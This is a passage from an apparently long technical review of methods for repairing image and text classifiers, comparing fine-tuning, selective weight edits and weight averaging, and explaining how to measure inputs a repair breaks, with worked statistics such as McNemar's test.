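The significance tests don't remove these doubts. They show that the gain recurred when Zohdinasab and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, but every repetition used the same test images and apparently the same original network. Suppose that fine-tuning the digit classifier repaired 30 test images and broke 18. The net gain of 12 would have a standard error of about √48 ≈ 7, so a new sample of 10,000 digits might show no gain. The gain on the reviews is far too large for sampling error to explain, but its cause is still unclear.

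### An experiment that included the missing control

Attaoui and Pastore (2025) did run the control in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, on a network that labels every pixel of a Mars photograph as soil, rock, sand or bedrock. They measured its accuracy on each image by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class by the number that have that label in either the network's output or the true labels. The image's score is the average over the classes, and 1 is perfect.

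Two related systems, DESIGNATE and ORBIT, generated the new training images. Both search a simulator for varied scenes that the network handles badly, and use a GAN to make the scenes look real. DESIGNATE guides its search with the simulator's true labels. ORBIT, which is newer, is for simulators that can't supply them. One version of ORBIT flips each image and checks whether the network's output flips too.

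Attaoui and Pastore trained the network for 100 more epochs on its 16,064 original images plus the generated ones. They trained the control for the same number of epochs on the original images alone. The table gives scores on 966 real test images.

| Training data for the extra epochs | 5th percentile | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the old network) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
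| Original images only | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Original and randomly generated images | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Original and ORBIT images (flipping version) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Original and DESIGNATE images | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Extra training alone produced half of ORBIT's gain in the median and a third of DESIGNATE's. On the worst images, it produced most of ORBIT's gain, raising the 5th percentile from 0.01 to 0.17, compared with about 0.20 for ORBIT. Attaoui and Pastore stress that ORBIT did better here than random images, which reached 0.11, but extra training alone did too.

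The generated images helped, since the mean rose only when the training data included them, but their contribution was modest. On the scale Attaoui and Pastore use, 0.5 means no difference and a small effect begins at 0.56. Compared with the control, ORBIT's best versions scored 0.53 and DESIGNATE scored 0.56.

The upper quartile fell in every retrained network, and it fell furthest in the control. So the extra epochs made the network worse on images it had handled well, and the generated images reduced that loss. The control's mean stayed at 0.49 despite the loss, which is a good reason to count broken inputs as well as average accuracy after any repair. Results from a pixel-labelling network on Mars images give little evidence about the size of the effect in a digit classifier, but they do make extra training a serious alternative to the explanation that Zohdinasab and colleagues give.

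### Control runs that would decide

Four more runs with the DeepAtash classifiers would distinguish between the explanations. Each should use the same number of epochs and the same learning rate as the original recipe, and any run that adds inputs should add the same number.

| Added to the original training data | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of extra epochs and of the lower rate |
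| Generated inputs from the target cell that the classifier already gets right | Whether failures help more than other new inputs |
| Failures from a distant cell | Whether the target features matter |
| Failures generated from training-set seeds | The effect of leakage from the test set |

If the run with nothing added also reaches 99.23% on the digits and 89.56% on the reviews, there is no gain left for better generalisation to explain. If that run stays at the old accuracy, and failures generated from training-set seeds still raise accuracy, better generalisation looks like the right explanation. A mixed result, as on the Mars images, is perhaps the most likely.

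The runs should start from several original networks, because a single network may have trained badly by chance the first time. Every run should be scored on a generated test set split by seed, and on digits of the other classes from the target cell. This needs little new work, because DeepAtash already finds inputs in the target cell that the classifier gets right and discards them at the end, and MNIST's training images can supply the seeds.

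Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report a second search, which would test the repair itself more strictly. The developer would run DeepAtash for another hour against the fine-tuned classifier, with fresh seeds and the same target. The first search found an average of 41 failing digits in or beside the cell. If the second finds five, the classifier has become much more reliable in that region. If it finds 41 again, fine-tuning has only moved the failures to slightly different digits.

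### Training on restyled and edited photographs

The idea of repairing a network with inputs modelled on its failures is older than DeepAtash. In *DeepRepair*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) consider a developer who has collected only a few failures in operation. They argue that fine-tuning on those alone would make the network overfit, so that it learned the particular examples and did badly on everything else.

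DeepRepair uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the look of another. If the failures are foggy photographs, it makes ordinary training images foggy and keeps their labels. It then fine-tunes the network on the original and restyled images, and penalises it for giving different answers to different versions of the same image. Restyling avoids much of the labelling problem because the content comes from a training image whose label is already known. The method suits fog, blur and noise, but it would not help with slanted digits, because slant is part of an image's content, not its style.

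Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three networks and 15 kinds of corruption. For each kind, they collected 1,000 failures to copy the style from and tested on the remaining failures, so accuracy again started at 0%. After fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 35% to 69% for the weakest network and from 62% to 80% for the strongest. Accuracy on clean images stayed level or improved.

These scores are much lower than DeepAtash's 97% to 99%, but the two tests are hardly comparable, and heavy corruption can make a photograph hard for anyone to recognise. A more informative comparison is with AugMix, a general augmentation method that distorts training images in standard ways without copying the style of the failures. On the weakest network, AugMix averaged 39% and DeepRepair 55%. On the strongest, the two scored about the same, so for a good network most of the benefit may come from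 varied training images of any kind. Two methods designed for repair, SENSEI and Few-Shot, mostly scored between 5% and 20%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes.

*DILLEMA*, which edits photographs with a diffusion model, describes retraining a ResNet18 network for 90 epochs on original and edited ImageNet images together. It reports a 52.27% increase in accuracy on the edited images and a 20.19% improvement on the original test set.

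The first figure could mean either that accuracy rose from 47% to 99% or that errors fell by about half. The second cannot be in percentage points, because the network's error on that test set started at only 5.26%. It may mean that errors fell by a fifth, to about 4.2%. The paper also doesn't say whether the edited images used for testing were kept out of training. There was no control run, and the edited images were made from test images, so the leakage problem in DeepAtash may apply here too.

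Some of the generated images may also have wrong labels. In a sample of 100 edited images that ResNet18 got wrong, people confirmed the label for 82.7%. A developer who trained on such failures without checking them could be using a wrong label about one time in six.

In a second experiment, on simulated street scenes, DILLEMA raised a pixel-labelling network's mIoU from 72.45% to 80.32% on edited scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original ones. Pedestrian recognition rose from 38% to 62%, but the paper reports slightly worse results for roads and vehicles. This experiment also lacked a run with extra training alone, and the retraining lasted 200 epochs.

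### When more hard examples cause more failures

All these studies judge side effects from a sample of test inputs. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) used tasks so small that they could check every possible input. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, under constraints that let them extract what each network had learned as Python code.

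One task was to count how often each value occurs in a list of up to seven values. One network with 100% accuracy on its sampled test set gave the wrong answer for a list of seven 4s. A separately trained network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists, and each of those 42 contained a value that occurred six or seven times. Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of the examples were built to have high counts, and retrained the network from scratch with five random starts. All five new networks answered correctly for every possible list.

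The same remedy failed on sorting. Before the change, networks failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible lists. The failures included lists of six identical values, and the targeted data corrected all of those in all five networks. But total failures went up:

| Training data for sorting | Average failures among 19,530 lists |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 11.0 |
| 15% high-count lists | 101.4 |
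| 30% high-count lists | 229.8 |
| 45% high-count lists | 47.8 |
| 30% targeted lists, duplicates removed from the ordinary part | 15.0 |
| 50% targeted lists, duplicates removed from the ordinary part | 11.6 |

A developer who tested only the lists of identical values would have reported a complete success. An ordinary test set might not have helped much either. With 2,000 random lists, failure rates of 11 and 47.8 in 19,530 would produce about one error and about five, a difference that is easy to dismiss as chance.

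Lee and colleagues suspect that repeated hard examples had displaced distinct ordinary ones. Only a few lists consist of identical values, so filling a training set of limited size with them repeats the same examples and leaves less room for others. Removing duplicates from the ordinary part brought the failures back to roughly the starting level, but no lower. One of the ten networks trained this way had no failures, but Lee and colleagues say they selected it from about 30 exploratory runs. The differences between the percentages are also uncertain. With 30% high-count lists, the five networks had between 16 and 579 failures, so an average of five doesn't establish that 30% is worse than 45%.

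DeepAtash avoids displacement by adding the generated inputs to the complete training set. The risk returns if a developer repeats the generated digits because 20 in 60,000 seem too few.

### Mixing ratio, learning rate, epochs and variety

If 670 generated digits and 60,000 originals each appear once per epoch, about 1.1% of the training examples are generated. To raise that share to 10%, each generated digit would have to appear about ten times per epoch. With only 20 generated digits, each would have to appear more than 300 times, and the network would probably memorise them. A developer who wants a larger share should therefore generate more inputs first, and should lengthen the epoch to keep every original example in it. No study here establishes a best ratio for a classifier. It seems sensible to try several, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and measure how much accuracy on old inputs falls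 with each.

Whether a learning rate is high or low depends on the rate used in the original training and on the training algorithm. DeepAtash kept the original rate for the digit classifier and chose a low one for the review classifier. DeepRepair and DILLEMA used a different algorithm and both started at 0.1, a rate more typical of training from scratch. At such rates, the parameters can change so much that the result is closer to a new model than to a repaired one. Its accuracy may be good, but larger changes also leave more room for errors on inputs that were classified correctly before. Starting at a tenth of the original rate is a cautious choice.

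The number of epochs matters less if the developer saves the network at intervals and picks the best version. Luo and colleagues consider only the saved versions that don't brake needlessly and whose error on the original task is at most 10% above the old model's. From these, they keep the one that scores best on the new task. For a digit classifier with 89 errors in 10,000, the 10% limit would allow eight more. The developer has to choose the version using a separate validation set, because its test accuracy can't be trusted if the test set was used to pick it.

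Variety is harder to set with a single number. Yu and colleagues sorted their collected failures into five clusters and drew styles from all of them. This raised average accuracy on unseen failures by 1.4, 1.8 and 3.1 points for the three networks compared with drawing at random, though random drawing did better in 12 of the 45 cases. On the Mars images, the median distance from a picture to its nearest neighbour differed by only 0.01 between ORBIT's pictures and randomly generated ones, but the 5th percentile was 0.20 for ORBIT against 0.11 for random generation. Both results suggest a modest benefit.

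For the DeepAtash recipe, variety of class probably matters more than variety of shape. The training half should include correctly labeled thin, slanted 3s and 6s as well as 5s, even if the classifier already reads them correctly. The 3s and 6s serve the same purpose as the scenes without a pedestrian. Without them, little in the training data would teach the network to distinguish a slanted 5 from other slanted digits.

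The inputs a network fails on also change as it is retrained. Luo and colleagues trained in five rounds, tested the model after each one, and gave the conditions with the highest remaining failure rates a larger share of the next batch of scenes. They also replayed some scenes from earlier rounds. A developer using a feature map could similarly generate new inputs in the cells where the latest version of the classifier still fails.

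## Repair methods that limit changes to other behaviour

Fine-tuning adjusts all of a network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of its connections, and mixing in the original data only partly protects the old answers. Some repair methods instead look for the few weights most closely tied to the failures and search for better values for only those weights.

### Finding the weights to change

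Arachne (Sohn and colleagues, 2019) ranks weights by their influence on the failing inputs. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) point out that this can select weights that many correct answers also depend on. Their method, NeuRecover, tries to exclude such weights.

NeuRecover measures a weight's influence in two ways. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *o*ᵢ the output of unit *i* for some input. The forward impact is *o*ᵢ × *w*ᵢⱼ, the signal the connection carries. The backward impact is ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The two can differ a lot, because a connection with a weight of zero carries no signal, but raising that weight might lower the loss sharply.

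Nakagawa and colleagues used a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, for their car classifier at Fujitsu. It calculates both impacts on the failing inputs and again on correct ones, and each time lists the highest-ranked weights. With *B* for backward and *F* for forward, it selects

*W* = (*B*_failed ∩ *F*_failed) \ (*B*_passed ∩ *F*_passed).

The weights to change are those on both lists for failing inputs, except any that are also on both lists for correct inputs. Suppose the lists for failing inputs are {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}, and the lists for correct inputs are {c, d, e} and {a, c, e}. Weights a and c are on both lists for failing inputs, but c is also on both lists for correct inputs, so only a remains. Changing a may still break some correct answers, because it is on one of the lists for correct inputs.

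The full NeuRecover also uses the training history, comparing the finished network with the version from one epoch earlier. Inputs that went from right to wrong in that epoch replace the failures, and inputs that went from wrong to right replace the correct ones. A selected weight must also have changed a lot in the same epoch. Tokui and colleagues assume that an answer the network recently had right is relatively easy to recover. This assumption suits a network that lost correct answers late in training better than one that never learned to read thin, slanted 5s. Nakagawa and colleagues used the simplified version because nobody had recorded their network's training history.

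### Searching for new values

Both versions then use particle swarm optimisation. The search keeps a group of candidates, each a list of new values for the selected weights. In every round, a candidate moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best values it has had, and partly towards the best values any candidate has had. The search needs no gradients, so it can score candidates by counting right and wrong answers directly. NeuRecoverLite starts half of its candidates at the old weights, which still give every previously correct answer.

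The core of NeuRecoverLite's score, or fitness function, is

fitness = *N*_patched / |*I*_neg| + *α* × *N*_intact / |*I*_pos|.

The first term is the share of the failing inputs *I*_neg that the new weights correct. The second is the share of a sample of correct inputs, *I*_pos, that stay correct, multiplied by a number *α* that the developer chooses.

With 100 failing inputs, 500 correct ones and *α* = 6, each repaired input adds 1/100 = 0.010 to the score and each broken one subtracts 6/500 = 0.012. Breaking one sampled input to repair another therefore lowers the score. With 1,000 correct inputs, each broken one subtracts only 0.006, so the same exchange raises the score. Nakagawa and colleagues give this as the reason for the odd result that doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 led to more broken inputs.

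However, this explanation is incomplete because the sample was random. A random sample twice as large should also contain about twice as many of the inputs that a given change breaks, and the total penalty should stay the same. The argument works better for the original NeuRecover, which samples the correct inputs with the largest errors first, so a larger sample adds inputs that are less likely to break. For a random sample, the result may be due to chance, since it comes from one pair of settings.

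Sampling also lowers the penalty for each broken input, which matters more for choosing *α*. If the 500 inputs come from 6,000 correct ones, each broken input in the sample represents about 12 in the full data. With *α* = 6, the penalty per broken input in the full data is then 6/6,000 = 0.001, and a change that repairs one input but breaks nine still raises the score. The developer would need *α* = 60 for breaking one input to lower the score as much as repairing one raises it. Nakagawa and colleagues list settings with *α* between 4 and 8.

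Their full formulas also contain loss terms, which appear to be inverted. The text describes a score that rises as the loss falls, but the printed terms divide the new loss by the old one, so a higher loss gives a better score. In the example above, a repair that halved the loss on the failing inputs would lower one of these terms from 1 to 0.5 and cancel the reward for 50 repaired inputs. (A second version of the formula multiplies this term by 0.25.) This is probably a misprint, because the original NeuRecover formula has the losses in its denominators, so a lower loss raises the score. But anyone who reuses the method should check the code, because a search with the printed formula would penalise repairs for reducing the loss.

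### Almost no repairs when nothing may break

Nakagawa and colleagues tried three repairs on their car images: one for partly hidden cars, one for cars seen from the front or back, and one for the front and back views after simulated drift. They searched by hand through 66 combinations of settings and averaged ten runs of each.

For partly hidden cars, the repair kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking some correct answers. For front and back views, it broke none and accuracy rose slightly. Under drift, it also broke none, but accuracy rose even less. When the repair was set up to rule out broken answers in both the training and the test data, very few images were repaired ("e.g., 0 or 1"), and some settings barely changed the weights. Raising *α* from 4 to 6 reduced both the number of broken images and the number of repaired ones.

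"None" also has a narrow meaning here. Nakagawa and colleagues say a repair has no regressions on single images if it breaks no correct answer within the target group. For the other images, they require only that overall accuracy does not fall. A repair could therefore break correct answers on side views as long as it corrected at least as many elsewhere.

It is also unclear which data Nakagawa and colleagues used to choose the settings. They had validation data, but their charts show the cases with the fewest regressions on the test data. If they chose the settings by those test results, the absence of regressions is a best case and not an estimate for new images. If each of 20 independent settings had a 5% chance of causing no regressions in the test set by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Nakagawa and colleagues say that nobody can easily guarantee the absence of regressions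 on unseen data, and they see the method's value mainly in protecting known cases.

One of their lessons applies to generated inputs. The score counts every repaired input equally, so the search favours failures that are easy to correct or that resemble many others. If 20 of the 100 failing inputs are variants of one unusual digit, correcting those variants raises the score as much as correcting 20 different digits. A developer could avoid this by giving each seed the same total weight.

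### How NeuRecover compares with retraining

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover with three networks on each of three image datasets. In one experiment, they targeted a single common mistake, such as classifying cats as dogs. The table shows their results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, converted from percentages to approximate numbers of test images.

| Method | Target failures corrected (of 339) | Correct answers broken (of 8,088) | Change in accuracy |
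|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.33 points |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.00 points |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.23 points |

NeuRecover made a tenth as many correct answers wrong as retraining did, but it corrected only 16 of its target failures. Most of its gain in accuracy came from correcting other failures. Arachne corrected seven times as many target failures as NeuRecover, but many of the errors it introduced were on images of dogs, which suggests that it simply made the network more likely to answer "cat". A repair based only on slanted 5s could likewise make the classifier more likely to answer "5".

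In this experiment, Tokui and colleagues retrained the network from its initial state with extra data rather than fine-tuning it. Retraining this way tends to change many answers even when the data hardly change, so fine-tuning would probably have broken fewer correct answers. In a broader experiment, where any failure counted as a target, retraining reached higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine reported comparisons, and in three of them it also broke a smaller share of the correct answers.

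### Stronger repairs of a few weights

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its method, RepTran, favours weights attached to units that are very active on the failures and whose activity varies differently on failures than on correct inputs. It changes 472 weights, whereas Arachne changed 11 on average. Over 18 small groups of failures, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the target failures in the test data and broke 1.5% of the correct answers, while Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%.

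These rates have very different bases. In the first group, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 target failures and broke about 80 of 9,118 correct answers. In its worst case, it corrected about 12 of 13 and broke about 490. Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable, which would be true only if the target failures do far more harm than the new ones. (The repair rate leaves out any other failures that the change happened to correct, so the net loss may be smaller.)

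The score makes this outcome likely because it gives the share of failures repaired a weight of 10 and gives no extra weight to the correct inputs. The first group had 19 target failures in the repair data, so correcting one raised the score by up to 10/19 ≈ 0.53. If the score covered all of the roughly 9,100 correct images in those data, breaking one lowered it by about 0.0001, so the search could break thousands of correct answers for one repair and still increase the score.

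*WARP* (2026) replaces the search with a constrained calculation for transformers that process text. The calculation minimises the change to one layer near the end of the network, while requiring that each listed failure gets a positive margin (the right class scores highest) and that the answers on a list of correct inputs stay the same. Because the calculation treats the network as approximately linear, *WARP* repeats it and then uses the resulting margins to guarantee the repairs. The guarantee is useful for a short list of inputs that must be right, but it doesn't cover unlisted inputs.

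*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also locates suspicious units before searching for new values, but it addresses hidden triggers, adversarial noise and unfairness. For hidden triggers, it finds the units by comparing the faulty network with a clean one. A developer whose network never learned a rare combination has no clean network for this comparison.

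### Edits that broke nothing

Changing a few weights can leave a network's other behaviour intact, at least in very small networks. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks with 433 parameters to check radiotherapy planning requests against four rules. Most of the faulty networks had seen one rule apply only when another did, so they never learned to apply it alone. Their training data lacked a combination of features, much like a white target cell.

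The language model Claude Opus 5.5 was given the rules and the raw weights for each of 18 networks and asked to correct it by rewriting weights. It repaired 16 of them, changing a median of three parameters. In 14 of the 16, none of about 420,000 test requests went from right to wrong. In the other two, 2 and 18 requests did.

In four pilot networks, the language model built the missing rule out of 12 internal units, 11 of which had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. Few existing answers depended on these units, which may explain why the edits broke so little. Rarely active units may be harder to find in a large image network, and no one can write down the rule for recognising a slanted 5.

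Fine-tuning did nearly as well. Nusrat and Nusrat trained the same 18 networks on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, which included the missing combination. With the networks' original training schedule, whose learning rate falls over time, fine-tuning repaired all 18 and broke a median of 3 requests and at most 114. With a higher, constant rate and fewer steps, it broke a median of 32 and at most 2,538. When they fine-tuned only the units that the language model had edited, the repair failed, so restricting training to those units was evidently not enough without knowing what values to give them. At best it corrected 78% of the target requests, and it changed between 128 and 1,952 other answers.

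Several of the edits also contained very large weights, up to 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when Nusrat and Nusrat ran the network in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save time and memory. In most of these cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, including those it should have passed to a physicist. A developer should therefore test a repair in the number format that the released classifier will use.

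*Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested whether a language model could correct a bias against one group of patients in a network with 209 parameters. Without tools, the model picked the wrong group in all three runs. When it was told the group and given a calculator, it came close to the requested correction, but a script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better and changed other patients' predictions less.

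### Sixteen methods on the same data

Most repair methods were tested on data their inventors chose, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025; ICSE 2026) tested 16 of them under the same conditions. It covered five image tasks, ranging from recognising MNIST digits with a small network (97.9% accuracy) to classifying ImageNet images with a 249-layer network (71.7%). It ran each method three times and used separate data for repairing the network, choosing a version and final testing. Some earlier evaluations, including DeepRepair's, had used part of the test data for the repair.

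You et al. sort repair methods by what they change. Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, usually on selected or altered data. Layer-level methods change chosen layers or add to the network's structure. Neuron-level methods, including Arachne and NeuRecover, change the weights of chosen neurons.

| Category | Methods | Runs counted | Relative change in accuracy | Failures repaired | Test inputs broken |
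|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 6 | 25 of 30 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 6 of 10 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level | 8 | 32 of 40 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Each run applies one method to one task. The 1.72% is the most surprising figure, because methods that change only selected units broke almost as many inputs as methods that change everything, but repaired half as large a share of the failures. On CIFAR-10, NeuRecover repaired about 47 of 5,000 test images and broke about 68, so accuracy fell from 86.22% to 85.80%.

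Methods within each category differ widely, which the averages don't show. I-REPAIR, which trains selected weights by gradient, broke 4.05% of inputs on average. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes, broke almost none but repaired nothing on four of the five tasks. DeepRepair, a model-level method that fine-tunes on restyled images, broke only 0.48%. How strongly a method changes the network's behaviour seems to matter more than how many weights it changes.

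The accuracy figures are too favourable because You and colleagues left out five model-level runs in which accuracy fell by more than 10%. If the average is taken over runs, counting each of these as a loss of exactly 10% would turn the model-level gain of 0.17% into a loss of about 1.5%. All five failures came from three of the six methods. The other three, including DeepRepair, worked on every task and made fairly small changes to the training data.

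Of the 63 runs that counted, only 11 repaired more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used model-level methods. Results were worse on larger networks. Apricot trains up to 20 copies of the network on parts of the data, then moves the original network's weights towards those of the copies that classified a failing input correctly. It repaired over 70% of the failures on MNIST but only 2.62% on a harder version of CIFAR-10, and it ruined the ImageNet network.

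You and colleagues also measured properties other than accuracy, including robustness, for which they counted how often adversarial noise could change a correct answer. Apricot cut this rate by 70% on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10, but raised it by 7% on photographs of faces. HUDD, which groups similar failures and retrains on images like them, raised accuracy by 5% on the harder version of CIFAR-10, but 6.59% of the test images there went from correctly to incorrectly classified. It also made the network easier to fool with adversarial noise on every task. Developers who fine-tune on generated failures should check for this loss of robustness, because HUDD also trains on images chosen to resemble failures.

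To measure fairness, they compared true and false positive rates between two groups on two tasks. Most methods changed the gap between the groups little. A layer-level method widened it the most, by 44% on face photographs, but only from 0.020 to 0.029. INNER, a neuron-level method, narrowed the gap on the same photographs by about a third.

All five tasks involve images, and the methods mostly ran with their inventors' recommended settings, so tuning might change the ranking. The layer-level averages depend on only two methods. But the same pattern appears in the Fujitsu case and in RepTran's results, where stronger repairs also broke more correct answers.

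### Keeping the old answers during training

A developer who fine-tunes can add a penalty for moving away from the old model where it was right. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with distillation, a technique in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. In its simplest form, such a penalty changes the training loss to

*L*_total = *L* + *λ* × Σ *D*(*p*_old(*x*), *p*_new(*x*)),

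where the sum covers training inputs that the old model classified correctly. *D* measures the difference between the two models' class probabilities, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The sum has to leave out the failures, because on those the new model would learn the old mistake.

The penalty starts to act before an answer changes. Suppose the old model gave a slanted 3 a probability of 0.90 for "3", and fine-tuning on slanted 5s has lowered it to 0.60. The model still answers "3", so the input doesn't count as broken, but the penalty already pushes the probability back up. It does this only for inputs in the training data, which is another reason to include slanted 3s and 6s. If *λ* is too high, the penalty will also hold back the repair of slanted 5s that look much like those 3s and 6s.

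*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves the old model's margins instead of all its probabilities. An input with a wide margin can tolerate a small shift in the boundary between two classes, so keeping margins wide prevents broken answers. The method reduced broken answers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet while maintaining or improving accuracy. However, its tests covered updates that add new classes to the model, not repairs to a target cell.

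Weight averaging needs no further training. The developer takes the old weights *θ*_old and the fine-tuned weights *θ*_new and sets

*θ* = (1 − *t*) *θ*_old + *t* *θ*_new.

A weighted average of the two models' weights gives the old model at *t* = 0 and the fine-tuned one at *t* = 1. The developer can try nine values in between, count the repaired and broken inputs on validation data for each, and keep the best. Averaging makes sense only if the new model was fine-tuned from the old one. In two networks trained separately, the same unit usually detects different things, so averaging their weights tends to produce a network much worse than either. Even after fine-tuning, a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, so applying half the weight change may keep much more or much less than half of the repair. You et al. did not include averaging among their 16 methods, so there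 is no comparable figure for how many answers it breaks.

One tested method combines the outputs of the old and new models, for example by averaging their probabilities. On face photographs, this reduced the number of inputs broken by the repair, as well as unfairness and vulnerability to noise, and kept accuracy fairly high. However, it requires running two networks on every input, and it can undo repairs. If the old model gives a slanted 5 a probability of 0.60 for "3" and 0.30 for "5", and the new model gives 0.40 and 0.55, the averages are 0.50 and 0.425, so the combined model wrongly answers "3".

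### When each method suits

The best starting point for repairing generated failures from a target cell is fine-tuning at a low learning rate on the full original data, with a penalty for changing answers that were already correct. This repairs more failures than searching for changes to a few weights, and the results for DeepRepair suggest that mild fine-tuning does not necessarily break more correct answers. If the repaired model still gets too many previously correct validation inputs wrong, averaging the old and new weights is a next step that takes little compute.

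A search over a few weights is worth trying when each new failure takes a lot of work to investigate. In safety work, engineers may have to investigate every input that the model gets wrong, and Tokui and colleagues argue that they must repeat this work when a repair changes which inputs fail, even if accuracy has risen. Tokui and colleagues discussed such needs with practitioners from more than ten companies, who gave examples such as a network misclassifying a stop sign. A developer who uses this method has to accept that most of the target failures will remain. If the network lacks the internal features to recognise the failing inputs at all, changing a few weights near its output will probably not help.

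Measurable features also allow a simpler safeguard. A program can compute the slant and boldness of each incoming digit, so the developer can keep both models and send digits in the target cell to the repaired one and all others to the old one. Answers outside the cell then cannot change. In the earlier example, the repaired model was right on 90% of inputs in the cell, and the old model was right on 99% of the others. Using both models would give an accuracy in operation of 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 99% = 97.2%, compared with 96.4% for the repaired model alone. Accuracy on the original test set would be 98.9% instead of 97.9%. The developer would have to store two models but run only one per input. The repaired model could still make new errors inside the cell, and the old model's failures just outside it would remain.

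## Testing whether the repair broke anything

Penalties, weight averaging and searches over a few weights can all reduce the number of broken inputs, but none guarantees that the repaired classifier will still correctly classify every new input the old one would have got right. The developer has to test for new errors. Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, point out that evaluations of neural networks focus on overall figures such as accuracy. They warn that frustrated users may abandon a "new and improved" model if it makes errors that the old one did not.

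### Three meanings of "no regression"

A developer who reports no regression may mean one of three things. The weakest is that overall accuracy on the test set has not fallen. A stronger claim is that accuracy has not fallen in any class or in any cell of the feature map. The strongest is that the new model still correctly classifies every input that the old one did. On a given test set, the strongest claim implies the other two, but neither implies it.

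If a repair corrects twenty 5s but causes errors on eight 3s that were previously classified correctly, overall accuracy on 10,000 test digits rises by 0.12 points. Accuracy on the roughly 1,000 3s in the set falls by about 0.8 points. If the repair also corrected eight other 3s, accuracy on 3s would stay level, but those eight new errors would remain.

For their digit and review classifiers, Zohdinasab and colleagues report only overall accuracy. That supports the weakest claim and leaves the other two open.

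At the level of single inputs, the usual measure is the share of formerly correct inputs that are now wrong, or negative flip rate:

broken share = (inputs the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (inputs the old model got right).

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses this denominator, the number of inputs the old model got right, for language models. Other researchers divide by all test inputs, which always gives a lower figure unless the old model got every input right. You et al. define the measure the first way but calculate it the second way. HUDD broke 6.59% of all test images on the harder version of CIFAR-10, which is about 10% of the 65.54% that the old network got right. The choice matters most in a target cell, where the old model may have got only 40 of 100 inputs right. If ten of those 40 break, the first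 definition gives 25% and the second gives 10%.

Dividing by all inputs has the advantage that the change in accuracy equals the repaired share minus the broken share. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, give an example in which two updates change accuracy on ten inputs by the same amount, but one breaks a single input and the other breaks three. They also updated real malware detectors in stages and found that, after an update, a detector missed up to 3–6% of the malware it had caught before. This could happen even when average performance on old data held up. Adding the penalty from positive-congruent training cut these losses by up to half.

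### Going from 89 errors to 77

In the DeepAtash experiment, accuracy on the 10,000 original test digits rose from 99.11% to 99.23%, so 89 errors became 77. (The second figure is an average over repeated fine-tuning, but it is simplest to treat it as one network.) Very different repairs could produce this result:

| | Right before and after | Repaired | Broken | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
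| Case A | 9,911 | 12 | 0 | 77 |
| Case B | 9,871 | 52 | 40 | 37 |

The two accuracies are consistent with any number of broken digits from 0 to 77. In case B, the broken share is 40/9,911, or 0.40%. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report which case is closer to the truth, but anyone with both networks could find out in minutes by comparing their answers on each image.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether two models differ in accuracy on the same inputs. It ignores every input that both models get right or both get wrong. If the repair made no difference to accuracy in the long run, each remaining input would be equally likely to be a repaired or a broken one, like heads and tails. With *R* repaired inputs and *B* broken ones, the statistic is

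*χ*² = (*R* − *B*)² / (*R* + *B*),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

In case B, this gives 12²/92 ≈ 1.6, which is not significant. A split at least as uneven as 52 to 40 would occur by chance more than one time in five. In case A, all 12 changes go the same way, which would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005. The same 0.12-point gain is therefore strong evidence of improvement in case A but weak evidence in case B.

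But McNemar's test checks only whether accuracy changed. In case B, the repaired model misread 40 of the 9,911 digits that the old model had read correctly. This count gives only an estimate of how often the repair would break other digits from the same source. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.30% to 0.55%, so among a million digits that the old model read correctly, the repaired one would probably misread between 3,000 and 5,500.

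### Why "no significant drop" does not show "no drop"

A significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and rejects it only if the data provide strong evidence against it. A small dataset can rarely provide such evidence.

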